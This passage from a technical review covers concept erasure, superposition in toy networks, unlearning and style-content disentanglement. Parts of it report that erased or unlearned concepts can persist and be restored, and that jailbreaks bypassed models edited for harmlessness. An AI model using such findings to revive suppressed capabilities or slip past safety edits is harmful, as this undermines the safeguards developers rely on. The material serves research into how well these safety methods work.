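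The protection matters only if the rest of the network stays fixed, or if later training penalises large weights. Holstege and colleagues proved that if two erasers delete the same direction, linear classifiers retrained without such a penalty make identical predictions after either one. The amount of linear information lost depends only on what the eraser deletes. On the X-rays, He and colleagues found that retrained linear classifiers scored within 0.009 of each other after SPLINCE and LEACE. Their impossibility result also applies to SPLINCE, which keeps the linear task signal by design.

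### Hiding a concept from nonlinear classifiers

Two groups can have the same average and still be easy to tell apart. If formal texts sit at −1 and 1 on some axis and casual texts sit at 0, both groups average zero, but squaring the values separates them perfectly. Real activations show a similar pattern. After He and colleagues applied LEACE to the facial attributes, linear classifiers scored 0.54 to 0.55 on new images, while small neural networks scored 0.86 to 0.90.

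Perfect erasure would make the activations statistically independent of the concept, so no classifier could predict the concept from them better than by guessing. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) works out how much other information can survive. It assumes that there are finitely many possible activations, that they outnumber the values of the concept, and that each activation belongs to only one value. Under these assumptions, perfect erasure is always possible, and the surviving information is at most H(X|A), the uncertainty that remains about the original activation X once the concept A is known.

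Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of formal complaints, formal invitations, casual complaints and casual invitations, and each of these four kinds has its own activation. Identifying the activation takes two bits, and one of them is the formality, so an eraser that removes formality can keep at most one bit. It keeps that bit by mapping both kinds of complaint to one point and both kinds of invitation to another.

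If 90% of the formal texts were complaints but only 50% of the casual ones were, the same eraser would leak formality, because a text at the complaint point would be more likely to be formal. The eraser could restore independence by sending four in nine of the formal complaints to the invitation point at random, but this would destroy some of the content. According to the paper, erasers should therefore reach the limit only when the groups have the same set of probabilities, in any order.

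This limit concerns only the number of bits kept, regardless of their use. An eraser could instead give one representation to formal complaints and casual invitations, and another to formal invitations and casual complaints. This would also hide formality perfectly and keep one bit, but nobody could tell a complaint from an invitation using the result. A high score on this measure therefore does not guarantee that the content someone cares about is still readable.

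In *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) make a much more pessimistic claim about removing harmfulness. Their theorem states that if activations depend on a concept at all, replacing every activation with the overall average changes them less than any non-constant map that makes them independent of the concept. They conclude that perfect erasure cannot preserve harmless information.

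The theorem is false as stated. If activations have two independent coordinates, one for harmfulness and one for topic, replacing the first with its average makes the activations independent of harmfulness and keeps the topic intact. This also changes the activations less than replacing them with a constant, which erases the variation in both coordinates.

The proof wrongly treats the edited activation as fixed once the concept is known. Independence requires only that the activation have the same distribution for every value of the concept, so the activation can still vary with the topic. Yang and colleagues also describe the LEACE condition as full independence, but it guarantees only zero covariance. Their experiments are better evidence that separating concepts is difficult. Jailbreaks, prompts meant to bypass a model's refusals, often succeeded against models trained with two activation-editing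 methods. This shows a weakness in those methods, but not that every method must fail.

Even if a perfect eraser exists, finding it may be very hard. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can hide a concept from every nonlinear classifier without damaging other information, unless someone knows in detail how the data was generated. They point out that a network could in principle encrypt a concept, making it infeasible even to detect.

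Some nonlinear erasers map activations into a richer space, then apply linear erasure there. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, explain that this protects only against classifiers that are linear in that space, so a nonlinear one can still recover the concept. Their method, Obliviator, trains a series of encoders to gradually reduce a general measure of statistical dependence on the concept while keeping information about the task. They found that erasure did less damage in more capable language models, whose activations already separated the concepts better.

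Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar's method, MANCE, is meant to limit the damage by keeping edits close to activations the network produces on natural inputs. It trains a small neural network to detect the concept and finds the change to each activation that would most affect the detector. It keeps only the part of that change along directions in which neighbouring natural activations vary. Each step is at most a tenth of the average distance to those neighbours, and the method trains a new detector every eight rounds. The strongest version, MANCE++, begins with LEACE and also removes two directions in which the groups differ in variance.

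The evaluation covered 119 settings. In 39 of them, the researchers erased sycophancy, gender or safety from one of 13 language models. The other 80 used images of faces, with 40 attributes to erase and two sets of control attributes for each. To measure leakage, the researchers trained a new neural network to predict the erased concept. Leakage was the number of percentage points by which its accuracy exceeded that of always guessing the most common label. They also limited how much accuracy on the control concepts could fall.

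With a budget of one point, LEACE left an average of 19.1 points of leakage in the text settings and MANCE++ left 1.7, but MANCE++ met the budget in only 33 of the 39 settings. With a budget of three points, MANCE++ met it in 37 settings and left 0.1 points. A version without the restriction to natural directions left 6 to 10 points even in the settings where it met the budget. Comparisons with Obliviator are less certain because the paper's tables are inconsistent. One shows Obliviator meeting the one-point budget in all 39 settings, with 4.3 points of leakage, while another shows it meeting the budget in only 13.

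Entanglement made it harder to erase a concept without damaging others. In the face images, MANCE++ met the one-point budget for 39 of the 40 attributes when the controls were the five attributes least correlated with the target, but for only 19 when they were the five most correlated. Gender in biographies was similarly hard to remove without affecting profession. MANCE++ reduced gender detection to chance in 3 of the 13 language models with a one-point budget and in 12 with a five-point budget.

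These results probably make the method look somewhat better than it is. For each budget, the researchers used the test data to choose which editing step to report, picking the one with the least leakage. They measured leakage with one kind of small neural network, so another kind of classifier might find more. They could detect damage only to the control concepts they had labelled, and each face setting had just 300 test images.

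### What a guarantee against classifiers leaves open

A network's later layers are nonlinear, so linear guardedness does not stop them from using a concept. Preventing this would require a guarantee against every classifier as powerful as those layers.

Erasers with the same guarantee can also affect a model very differently. Belrose and colleagues erased parts of speech before every layer of LLaMA 7B and measured how well it predicted text, in bits per byte (lower is better). The figure rose from 0.69 to 1.73 with LEACE and to 3.24 with spectral attribute removal (SAL), another linear eraser, but stayed at 0.69 when they removed random directions. Both erasers prevent linear classifiers from detecting the concept, so the larger increase with SAL must come from damage to something else. Some of the increase with LEACE may have the same cause, which makes it hard to tell how much the model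 relies on parts of speech.

Removing gender from the biographies also improved fairness less durably than the guarantee might suggest. The profession classifier had recognised men's and women's professions at different rates, with a typical gap of 0.198 between men and women in the same profession. LEACE reduced the gap to 0.084, but it rose to 0.158 when Belrose and colleagues refitted the classifier on the erased activations. LEACE makes the average activations of men and women equal only across all professions together, so a classifier can still treat male and female nurses differently.

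## Experiments on small networks whose features are known

The erasure experiments on biographies and X-rays could detect damage only to concepts that someone had labelled. In a toy network, researchers invent the features and generate every input from them, so every feature is labelled. They can then check exactly whether removing one feature harms another, and whether a feature that has disappeared from the output is still inside the network.

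### Packing five features into two dimensions

The standard example is the network in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which is trained to compress a list of feature values into a shorter list and then rebuild the original.

1. Each feature in the input x is zero with a fixed probability, called the sparsity. Otherwise it takes a random value between 0 and 1.
2. The hidden layer computes h = Wx. The matrix W has one column for each feature, and that column is the feature's direction.
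3. The output is x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b). The network measures h along each feature's direction and adds a bias, a learned constant. The ReLU function then replaces negative results with zero.
4. Training reduces the squared error on each feature, weighted by how important the experimenter has made it.

Without the ReLU, the network keeps as many features as it has dimensions and drops the rest. Adding the ReLU lets it store more when the features are sparse. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with a ReLU to store five features in two dimensions. When every feature was always active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon.

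Opposite directions work for the same reason that two rare features could share one number in the earlier example. With W = [1, −1] and no biases, the two outputs are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). The network reproduces the inputs (0.7, 0) and (0, 0.4) exactly. But the input (0.7, 0.4) gives h = 0.3 and the output (0.3, 0), so the first feature is too small and the second is missing.

Sharing an axis is therefore worthwhile if the two features rarely occur together. Shi and colleagues calculate the error for two independent features, each present with probability p and otherwise absent. Sharing gives an expected squared error of 2p², because both outputs are wrong whenever both features are present. Storing one feature and always reporting the other as absent gives an error of p. At p = 0.1 the errors are 0.02 and 0.1, and sharing has the lower error whenever p is below one half.

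Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI replicated the core results. The Redwood team also found that the conditions for superposition looked quite different with other activation functions. Tom McGrath at DeepMind found that when two features are common and both important, the network may give them nearly the same direction even if they are uncorrelated.

Correlations between features change how the network arranges them. In Elhage and colleagues' experiments, features that never occurred together tended to take opposite directions, while features that always occurred together tended to be perpendicular, or side by side if there was no room for that. If space was tighter still, the network merged the features that occurred together, storing their sum and ignoring their difference. If formality and complaint merged in this way, an activation would record how much of the two a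 letter contained in total but not how much of each, so no edit to the activation could reliably change one alone.

One network stored 20 features in ten dimensions. The features came in two sets of ten, and those in a set always occurred together. Within each set the features' directions were nearly perpendicular, so most of the overlap was between the sets. An edit tested only on inputs from one set could appear to work and still damage features in the other. Elhage and colleagues caution that such local arrangements are not enough to support claims about a model's behaviour on all inputs.

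### Overlap that helps reconstruction

In the basic toy model the features are independent, so overlap can only add noise. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, used real text instead. Their features were 10,000 common words, each set to one if it appeared in a passage and zero if it did not. The network had the same form as before, and its reading for a word before the ReLU was the sum of three parts:

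- the word's own contribution
- the contributions of other words in the passage whose directions overlap with it
- the bias

When "Christmas" was the only word in the input, the network's output for it was 0.2 instead of the correct value, 1. The direction for "December" overlaps with the one for "Christmas", so "December" raised the output when both words appeared. In 81% of the test passages containing "Christmas", the other words brought the output closer to 1. The share was also 81% for "Beatles", which the network could hardly reconstruct without related words. A negative bias limited false positives in passages that mentioned December but not Christmas.

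Networks used this kind of overlap more when the hidden layer was very narrow or when training penalised large weights. Giving each of 10,000 words its own direction of length one requires a total squared weight of 10,000, whereas a network with 1,000 dimensions that captures only the main patterns of co-occurrence needs about 1,000.

Features can be read separately even when their directions overlap. The directions for the months formed a circle in calendar order, because neighbouring months tend to appear in the same passages. No two of these directions were perpendicular, yet a linear decoder recovered 98% of the variation in the months. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could recover at least half the variation in the 522 most frequent words, while 4,073 rarer words needed a nonlinear decoder.

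Prieto and colleagues did not try deleting a word, but we can estimate the effect using invented numbers. Suppose that "Christmas" contributes 0.7 to its own reading, "December", with a direction of length one, contributes 0.5 to that reading, and the bias is −0.5. The output is then 0.2 for "Christmas" alone, which matches the measured value, 0.7 for both words together, and zero for "December" alone.

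An oblique projection can delete "December" from a passage that contains both "December" and "Christmas" without changing the direction for "Christmas", though it causes the stretching described in the previous section. The output for "Christmas" still falls from 0.7 to 0.2, because "December" no longer contributes to it. An orthogonal projection also removes the part of "Christmas" that lies along "December". This reduces the word's own contribution to 0.45, which is less than the bias subtracts, so the output falls to zero.

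A network can therefore perform worse on a feature even when the feature's direction is left intact. Deletion may also be incomplete. If someone deletes "Christmas" instead, a classifier can still use the other seasonal words to guess that the passage was about Christmas.

### Hiding one of two opposite features

Samanta and colleagues tested deletion directly. Their network compressed 16 independent features, each present in 10% of inputs, into four dimensions. They fixed two features, A and B, in exactly opposite directions, so the hidden layer recorded only their difference. They then trained the rest of the network to rebuild all 16 features.

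They measured detection of B with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the ranking score used in the X-ray study. Here it is the probability that the output for B is higher on a random input with B than on a random input without B, so chance is again 0.5. The table gives averages over 30 networks.

| Intervention | Detection of B (AUROC) | Squared error on A |
|---|---|---|
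| None | 0.853 | 0.0203 |
| Delete the shared axis | 0.499 | 0.0457 |
| LEACE | 0.502 | 0.0440 |
| Train B's output to stay small | 0.504 | 0.0203 |

Deleting the axis removed B but more than doubled the error on A. Always reporting A as absent would give an error of about 0.041, so the network had lost all useful information about A.

The last row shows the effect of a penalty on B's output. Samanta and colleagues kept the first layer fixed and trained only the output weights and biases. B disappeared from the output and A was unharmed. The design guarantees the result for A, because each output has its own weights and the penalty applied only to B's output.

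However, B was still in the hidden layer. In a larger set of 100 networks, restoring B's earlier bias raised the AUROC from 0.505 to 0.815. Training had made the bias so negative that the ReLU's output no longer reflected B, although the score before the ReLU still did. For example, suppose that this score, without the bias, is 0.3 when B is present and 0.1 when it is absent. A bias of −0.5 makes both outputs zero, whereas a bias of −0.1 makes them 0.2 and zero.

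The recovery was partial. With the threshold set to allow about 1% false alarms, the restored network detected 35.5% of inputs containing B. The method also needs the old bias from a saved copy of the network, so it can be used to diagnose hidden information but not to attack a finished model without that copy.

A larger output for B does not by itself show that the network has recovered B. When Samanta and colleagues replaced the ReLU with an absolute value, the output rose but the AUROC fell to 0.159. A pushes B's score further below zero, so after taking the absolute value, the output for B is largest when only A is present. A test of whether a network has recovered a feature therefore needs examples without that feature.

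The same kind of hiding occurred when A and B were perpendicular, and restoring the bias brought the AUROC to 0.811. With GELU, a smoother function than the ReLU, the penalty made B's output about twenty times smaller but barely changed the AUROC, from 0.853 to 0.851. Rescaling the output would still have made B detectable.

Networks can also learn opposite directions without having them imposed. The learned directions for A and B were nearly opposite in 13 of 240 runs when A and B occurred independently, and in 116 of 240 when they never occurred together. Samanta and colleagues also tested a separate group of 30 networks with learned directions, not selected for any particular arrangement. Restoring the bias in these networks raised the AUROC only from 0.540 to 0.658.

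### When the first layer can change

Restoring the bias stopped working when the penalty training could also change the first layer. In networks where A and B were initially opposite, the length of B's direction shrank from 0.2 to 0.0023. The restored bias then gave an AUROC of 0.501, and the score of a linear probe on the hidden layer fell from 0.867 to 0.511.

To find the cause, Samanta and colleagues took networks in which they had already hidden B and trained them further in three ways:

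- **Train the other 15 outputs, with B appearing in the inputs as usual.** The length of B's direction fell to 0.0025, although nothing in this training penalised B's output.
- **Train the same outputs, with B always set to zero.** The length stayed at exactly 0.2.
- **Train only B's output, still with the penalty.** The length fell only to 0.176.

Most of the shrinkage therefore came from training the other outputs. B was independent of the other features, so its presence in the hidden layer could only disturb their reconstruction. Samanta and colleagues proved for a simplified case that the extra error grows with the square of B's contribution, so training the other outputs shrinks that contribution.

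The proof requires B to be independent of the features that stay. In Prieto and colleagues' networks, "December" helps to rebuild "Christmas", so training the output for "Christmas" could preserve "December" instead of weakening it. The second experiment also suggests a problem for unlearning, because training on a retain set with no trace of the unwanted concept may not push the network to remove that concept.

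The shrunken direction still carried some information about B. A more flexible classifier, built from decision trees, could detect B with an AUROC of 0.718, down from 0.931 before the penalty training. Adding a small amount of random noise to the hidden layer reduced the AUROC to 0.506, which is close to chance.

### Erased clauses that return

Samanta and colleagues hid a feature by penalising its output. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested standard unlearning methods on networks whose weights people can read directly. These two-layer networks learned to decide whether a list of true and false values satisfied a logical formula. For example, a formula might hold if variables 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all true, or if variables 0, 3, 7 and 9 are all true. Each of these groups is a clause, and each clause stood for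 one concept. Some neurons have large positive weights on the variables in a clause, so researchers can see from the weights whether the clause is still there.

Kodama and colleagues compared three ways of erasing a clause:

- **Gradient ascent** reverses training, increasing the network's error on examples of the clause.
- **Task vectors** use a copy of the network that has received extra training on the clause. The method subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original network.
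- **Distillation** trains a new network to imitate the old one using only examples of the other clauses.

They chose settings that stopped the network from detecting the target clause while preserving the others as well as possible. They then fine-tuned each network for up to 60 rounds on the other clauses alone. They counted the target as recovered once the network detected it in at least 80% of the inputs that satisfied it. The distances below compare the clause weights before and after erasure, with 0 meaning the same direction and 1 meaning perpendicular.

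| Method | Distance from original weights | Target recovered, separate variables | Target recovered, shared variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000–0.002 | 46% of runs | 83% of runs |
| Task vectors | 0.003–0.017 | 83% of runs | 100% of runs |
| Distillation | 0.971–1.013 | 0% of runs | 6% of runs |

Gradient ascent and task vectors had left the encoding of the clause almost unchanged. The network often began to detect the clause again without seeing any examples of it, and did so more often when the clauses shared variables. The distilled networks resisted this because they started from random weights and never had the old encoding. They learned the clause in a median of 17 rounds when trained on it directly, but did not learn it within 60 rounds when the training data covered all the clauses.

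Kodama and colleagues argue that recovery reverses the original erasure. During recovery, the weights moved almost entirely along the line they had moved along during erasure. But this measure does not distinguish movement towards the old weights from movement further away. The variables in a clause also play the same role, so any training may tend to move their weights together. The clause's return in the network's behaviour is stronger evidence that its encoding had survived.

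### What carries over to large models

Experiments on toy networks, where every feature is known, confirm that a concept can remain even when it is missing from the output or a linear probe fails to find it. Unlearning can also leave an encoding that later training on other material brings back. These results do not establish whether a particular language model behaves this way, but relearning experiments on language models test this directly.

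Superposition probably occurs in large models too. Elhage and colleagues expected it to, but were much less sure that the neat geometric shapes would also appear. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) developed a way to estimate the extent of superposition using SAEs. In toy models, where the true extent was known, their estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with it. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, they found the most features per neuron in the early layers. Some small networks trained on algorithmic tasks showed no superposition, probably because their inputs were not sparse.

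A penalty on hidden activations removes superposition from the toy models, but it also increases their error. Elhage and colleagues expected the loss of performance to be large in language models, which have many rare features to store. This makes it harder to separate concepts just by giving each one its own dimension.

The exact checks do not carry over, because Bereska and colleagues had no known list of features and had to rely on the ones an SAE found. The toy concepts are also much simpler than harmfulness or honesty. B is a single number that the experimenter can set to zero without changing any other input.

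Samanta and colleagues also restored a bias in a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, after training it to avoid one token. The token's average probability rose from 0.0031 to 0.0035. But raising a token's bias always raises its probability if nothing else changes, so this result does not show that the network had recovered its ability to predict the token in the right contexts.

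## Systems trained to split writing style from content

Text style transfer means rewriting a text in another style while keeping its meaning. Researchers invented the features in the toy networks, but here they train networks on real writing to represent style and content separately. The field is therefore a long-running test of whether training can separate the two.

*From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (Troiano, Velutharambath and Klinger, 2021) lists three requirements for style transfer: the output must have the new style, keep the content, and read as if a person wrote it. A network can learn the task as a kind of translation if matching pairs exist, such as Shakespeare's lines and their modern English versions, but such pairs are scarce. A typical collection has many formal letters and many casual ones, but no letter in both versions, so nothing in the data shows the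 network what has to stay the same.

One solution is to delete words that mark one style, such as "kindly", and insert words that mark the other. This works only for styles that have such markers. For other styles, researchers mostly tried to remove the style from the network's internal representation.

### An encoder, a discriminator and a decoder

The usual method is adversarial training, in which two parts of the system have opposing goals:

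1. An encoder turns the letter into a list of numbers, the content code.
2. A discriminator, which is a small classifier, learns to predict the letter's style from the code.
3. A decoder receives the code and a label for the style, and learns to rebuild the letter.
4. Training rewards the encoder for accurate rebuilding and penalises it when the discriminator can predict the style.

To make a formal letter casual, a developer keeps the letter's code and changes its style label. If the code contains no information about formality, the decoder can get the style only from the label.

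In *Multiple-Attribute Text Style Transfer*, Subramanian, Lample and colleagues (2018) tested whether the codes were free of style. They trained a system of this kind on texts labelled positive or negative, treating sentiment as the style. Then they trained a new classifier, with the same architecture as the discriminator, on the codes the trained system produced.

| Weight of the penalty | Discriminator's accuracy in training | New classifier's accuracy on test data |
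|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.5% | 93.8% |
| 0.01 | 75.5% | 91.3% |
| 0.1 | 57.6% | 94.5% |
| 1 | 52.8% | 86.1% |
| 10 | 51.9% | 85.2% |

With the heaviest penalty, the discriminator did little better than chance, yet the new classifier still recovered the sentiment 85% of the time. The two classifiers had the same design, so the discriminator was not too simple to detect the sentiment. More likely, it failed because the encoder kept changing during training, and the discriminator was always learning to read outdated codes.

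Colombo, Clavel and Piantanida (2021), in *A Novel Estimator of Mutual Information for Learning to Disentangle Textual Representations*, give a mathematical reason why a failing discriminator proves so little. Let I be the mutual information between the code and the style, meaning how much the code reduces uncertainty about the style. Then

I ≥ H − CE

- H is the uncertainty about the style before anyone sees the code. It is one bit if there are two equally common styles.
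- CE is the discriminator's cross-entropy, its average penalty for assigning low probability to the correct style.

A discriminator that always outputs "50% formal, 50% casual" has a cross-entropy of one bit. The formula then gives a lower bound of zero bits on the information the code holds about style, which is true of every code. Adversarial training therefore lowers this bound, but the actual amount of information can stay high. A successful classifier gives a more informative bound. If the two sentiments are equally common, 85% accuracy shows that the code holds at least about 0.4 bits of information about sentiment.

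### Rewriting with an entangled code

Subramanian and colleagues then built a system without a discriminator. They trained it partly by back-translation, a technique from machine translation. For example, the system rewrites a formal letter as a casual one. It is then trained to reproduce the original letter from that casual version and the label "formal".

This training teaches the decoder to follow the label. The code for the casual version may still contain traces of casual style, but the target output is a formal letter, so the decoder learns to override them. An ordinary autoencoder isn't trained to do this, because its code and label always agree.

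On short Yelp reviews, the system produced the requested sentiment in 85% of cases, compared with 71% for the researchers' own adversarial system. The two systems also differed in other ways, so a cleaner test is to add only a discriminator to the new system. On full-length reviews, this barely changed accuracy, from 87% to 86%, but lowered the overlap with the original wording from 54.5 to 45.5 on a 100-point scale. Subramanian and colleagues concluded that controlled rewriting does not require disentanglement. They did not claim that disentanglement is undesirable, and because a discriminator may fail to remove the style, we cannot tell from their comparison how a code with no style information would perform.

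A good rewrite is weak evidence that a system separates style from content internally. A system can turn a tenant's formal complaint about a boiler into a casual one about the same boiler even if the original's formality can still be detected in the system's internal code. A poor rewrite is equally hard to interpret, because the decoder can ignore the style label even if the code contains no information about the original style.

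### Gains from pushing style and content apart

John, Bahuleyan and Mou (2019), in *Disentangled Representation Learning for Non-Parallel Text Style Transfer*, reported that separating style from content helps a system change a sentence's style. Their encoder produces an eight-number style vector and a 128-number content vector. They train the style vector to predict the sentence's sentiment and the content vector to predict its words, excluding sentiment words and common function words. Two discriminators penalise information about sentiment in the content vector and information about ordinary words in the style vector. To rewrite a sentence, the system keeps its content vector and replaces its style vector with the average style vector for the other sentiment.

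Without these extra rewards and penalties, replacing the style vector changed the sentiment of Yelp reviews only 10.6% of the time. Penalising sentiment in the content vector alone raised this to 78.2%. Adding the reward for sentiment in the style vector raised it to 91.2%, but the output then shared few words with the original. The full system changed the sentiment 93.4% of the time and restored the word overlap. The best earlier system in the comparison reached 81.8%.

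These gains are compatible with Subramanian and colleagues' result. John and colleagues' decoder always received two vectors from the same sentence during training, so it never had to produce a positive sentence from the content of a negative one. Sentiment left in the content vector could therefore pull the output back towards the original sentiment, and removing it would help.

The separation was still incomplete. On Yelp reviews, a classifier reading the content vector identified sentiment with 65.8% or 69.7% accuracy, depending on the type of autoencoder, compared with 60.2% for always guessing the more common sentiment. John and colleagues describe this as slightly better than guessing. The content vector's advantage over guessing was larger on Amazon reviews, where its accuracy was 67.5% or 69.3%, compared with 51.2% for guessing and only about 82% for the style vector. Its improvement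 over guessing was therefore more than half the style vector's. The discriminators were also linear, so training penalized only weakly any sentiment information that required a nonlinear classifier to detect.

### The cost in content

Colombo and colleagues measured the effect of making the separation stricter. They replaced the discriminator's penalty with one based on an upper limit on mutual information. Lowering this limit should force down the mutual information itself, but they had to estimate part of the limit with another trained network, so the guarantee is only approximate. They varied the strength of the penalty and trained a new classifier on each set of codes to see how much information about sentiment remained.

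Removing more of the sentiment information from the codes made it easier to change the sentiment of short Yelp reviews, but the rewritten reviews kept less of the original content and were less fluent. The new penalty also gave finer control than adversarial training, which produced stuttering text at high strengths. When the attribute was restaurant category, with five options, instead of sentiment, adversarial training broke down even with a penalty weight of 0.01.

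Some of this trade-off seems to come from the task itself, because Subramanian and colleagues' system showed a similar one without being trained to remove style from its internal code. One configuration changed the sentiment 87% of the time and scored 14.6 for overlap with rewrites by people, while another changed it 74% of the time and scored 31.2. The overlap scores are a rough guide to content, because copying the input unchanged scored 30.6.

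Performance suffered less when the goal was to classify a text rather than rewrite it. Colombo and colleagues removed information about the writer's race from representations of tweets. A new classifier could then predict race no better than chance, and accuracy on the main task fell by about 5%. A classifier needs only the content relevant to its task, whereas a decoder has to reproduce the whole sentence.

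### Whether sentiment is a style

Most of these experiments treat sentiment as style, which is questionable. One of John and colleagues' systems turned a sentence praising a restaurant's food and service into one calling the food bland. A reader would say the second sentence contradicts the first. A casual version of the tenant's letter, by contrast, makes the same complaint as the formal one.

John and colleagues acknowledge that "style" is a vague term in language research and call sentiment a convenient starting point. It is convenient because star ratings on review sites provide millions of free labels. Subramanian and colleagues define content as anything in a text that does not depend on the chosen attributes. Under this definition, as under the one based on pairs of images, what counts as style depends on the choice of data. If cold soup appears mainly in bad reviews, the soup's temperature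 counts as style. Subramanian and colleagues even treat the type of restaurant as an attribute to change, although most people would call that the topic.

These systems can produce the requested sentiment but change what the text describes. When Subramanian and colleagues' system changed a social media post from annoyed to relaxed, it replaced a speeding ticket outside the writer's workplace with a haircut and a foot massage. John and colleagues' system rewrote a complaint about a disappointing plate of lettuce and Italian meats as praise for a beautiful setting with German flavours.

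The choice of which words count as content also affected the measured success. John and colleagues set part of the boundary between style and content before training by using a ready-made list to exclude sentiment words from the words that the content vector had to predict. The system changed the sentiment 93.4% of the time when both sentiment words and common function words were excluded, compared with 82.2% when neither was.

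This makes the leftover sentiment harder to interpret. Even without words such as "terrible", a review that mentions a long wait and a cold meal is probably negative, so a code that records those facts will also predict the sentiment. The classifiers' success therefore shows that the codes were not independent of sentiment, but not how much of the leftover sentiment was style that a better method could have removed.

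In *Style versus Content*, Jafaritazehjani, Lecorvé and colleagues (2020) tested a range of adversarial systems, probed their internal representations and concluded that these systems cannot usefully separate style from content. Their case study was also sentiment, so the result is weaker evidence about formality or punctuation. Formality can be hard to separate from content too. Troiano and colleagues give the example of "Please, let us know of your needs" made casual as "What do you want?", which keeps the question but loses most of the offer of help.

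### Learning style from authorship

Other systems train only a representation, without a decoder. A style embedding is a vector for a whole text, trained so that texts in similar styles have similar vectors. If people tend to keep their own style, authorship can serve as a style label without manual annotation. In contrastive training, the network learns to produce vectors that are close together for texts by the same author and further apart for texts by different authors.

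If one person writes mostly about football and another about gardening, a network can tell them apart by topic without learning anything about style. Restricting it to supposedly topic-neutral features may not help. *One-Shot Style Transfer LLM Log-Probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Mikros and Argiri that found many such features correlate with topic.

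Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, tried to control for topic by how they chose training examples. Each example contained two Reddit posts by one author and a third by someone else. The third post came from the same conversation as the first, from the same forum, or from anywhere in the collection. Posts in the same conversation are about roughly the same thing, so topic is much less helpful in telling writers apart.

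The AUROC, for which chance is 0.5, measured how well each network recognised posts by the same author. A network trained without topic control scored 0.79 when the different-author posts came from anywhere, but 0.58 when they came from the same conversation, so most of its apparent skill had depended on topic. A network trained with posts from the same conversation scored between 0.69 and 0.71 on every version of the test.

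A harder test makes the network choose between matching style and matching content. It builds on the matching task in *Does It Capture STEL?* (2021), which defines style as how something is said. Given a casual complaint about the boiler, for example, the network should choose a casual invitation over a formal version of the same complaint. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time. RoBERTa, the language model that Wegmann and colleagues started from, chose the matching style only 5% of the time. Training on authorship without topic control raised this to at most 24%, and the best version with topic control reached 42%.

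Even the best network therefore followed content more often than style on average. Results varied greatly by type of style, from 69% for formality to 4% for the use of contractions. Contractions are a very hard test because replacing "did not" with "didn't" barely changes a sentence. Style training also lowered accuracy on the original matching task, where content doesn't help, from 80% for RoBERTa to 71%, although ambiguous test items may explain some of the drop.

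### Paraphrases that change one feature

Posts from the same conversation can still differ in content. Patel, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *StyleDistance*, used GPT-4 to write pairs of sentences with nearly the same meaning, one with a given style feature and the other with less of it or none. For example, one sentence might use the active voice and its partner the passive. They made 100 pairs for each of 40 features. People who checked a sample agreed with the labels 92% of the time.

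Patel and colleagues then combined the sentences into about 320,000 training examples. Each example has a first sentence, a second in the same style, and a third in a different style. The first sentence's vector should be closer to the second's than to the third's. For example, an active sentence should be closer to an active sentence on a different subject than to its own passive paraphrase. In half of the examples, only the third sentence has the same content as the first, so relying on content gives the wrong answer.

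On an extended version of the test that sets style against content, Wegmann and colleagues' model averaged 22%, a model trained only on the synthetic sentences averaged 31%, and one trained on both synthetic and Reddit data averaged 29%. All three scored below the 50% expected from guessing. The improvement also depended partly on training on the relevant features. When Patel and colleagues left six features out of training and tested the model on unfamiliar ones, the average fell from 31% to 22%, and the score for contractions fell from 22% to zero.

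The dispute about sentiment also applies to the list of 40 features, which includes positive sentiment, sarcasm, and writing about oneself instead of a third person. Changing "I broke the boiler" to "she broke the boiler" changes who was responsible. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that some of their features overlap with content, and they aimed for paraphrases as close as possible.

### Style embeddings in 2026

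*STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026) compared 40 models on 96 datasets in seven languages and found that no model was best at everything. The table shows English results for five of the models. LUAR and STAR were trained on authorship without controlling for topic, while Jina is a general-purpose model trained to capture meaning.

| Model | Same author? Topic helps | Same author? Topic does not help | Finding an author's other texts | Choosing style over content |
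|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUAR (CRUD version) | 86.6 | 61.2 | 77.6 | 10.6 |
| STAR | 88.4 | 58.3 | 67.0 | 14.1 |
| Wegmann and colleagues' model | 79.4 | 65.6 | 45.9 | 32.3 |
| StyleDistance | 75.5 | 62.2 | 49.6 | 44.2 |
| Jina v3 | 88.8 | 44.8 | 47.4 | 5.5 |

In the first two columns, a score of 50 is chance. Jina scored 88.8 where topic could help, higher than any specialised style model in the table, but fell below chance where topic could not help. A high score on an ordinary authorship test is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned style. The models with topic control did best where topic gave no help, but they were much worse at finding an author's other texts in a large collection. People tend to return to the same subjects, so a model that ignores topic loses a useful clue.

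The last column is the closest to a direct test of separation, because in several of its datasets a text with the same topic but the wrong style competes with the correct answer. StyleDistance scored highest of the five, but its training data included two of the 11 datasets. Without those two, its lead over Wegmann and colleagues' model shrinks to about two points. Rivera Soto and colleagues say that every model has a lot of room for improvement, and that style and content may not be fully distinct.

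Some researchers have returned to separate codes for style and content. *Explainable Disentangled Representation Learning for Generalizable Authorship Attribution* (Man, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses one encoder for each and a decoder that rebuilds the text from both. A discriminator predicts whether two style codes come from the same author and whether two content codes share a topic, and generates written explanations of its answers. On a 100-point measure of how highly the system ranked the correct author, adding this stage raised the score from 94.0 to 97.0 on Amazon reviews and from 57.9 to 61.0 on a second dataset.

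Unlike the older discriminators, this one is trained toward the same objective as the encoders. Training rewards each code for carrying its own kind of information, but doesn't specifically penalize style that remains in the content code. General pressure to compress both codes may remove some of that style. The better rankings show that the style code became more useful for identifying authors, which could happen even if the content code could still be used to identify them.

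## Whether style and harmfulness can be read off as directions

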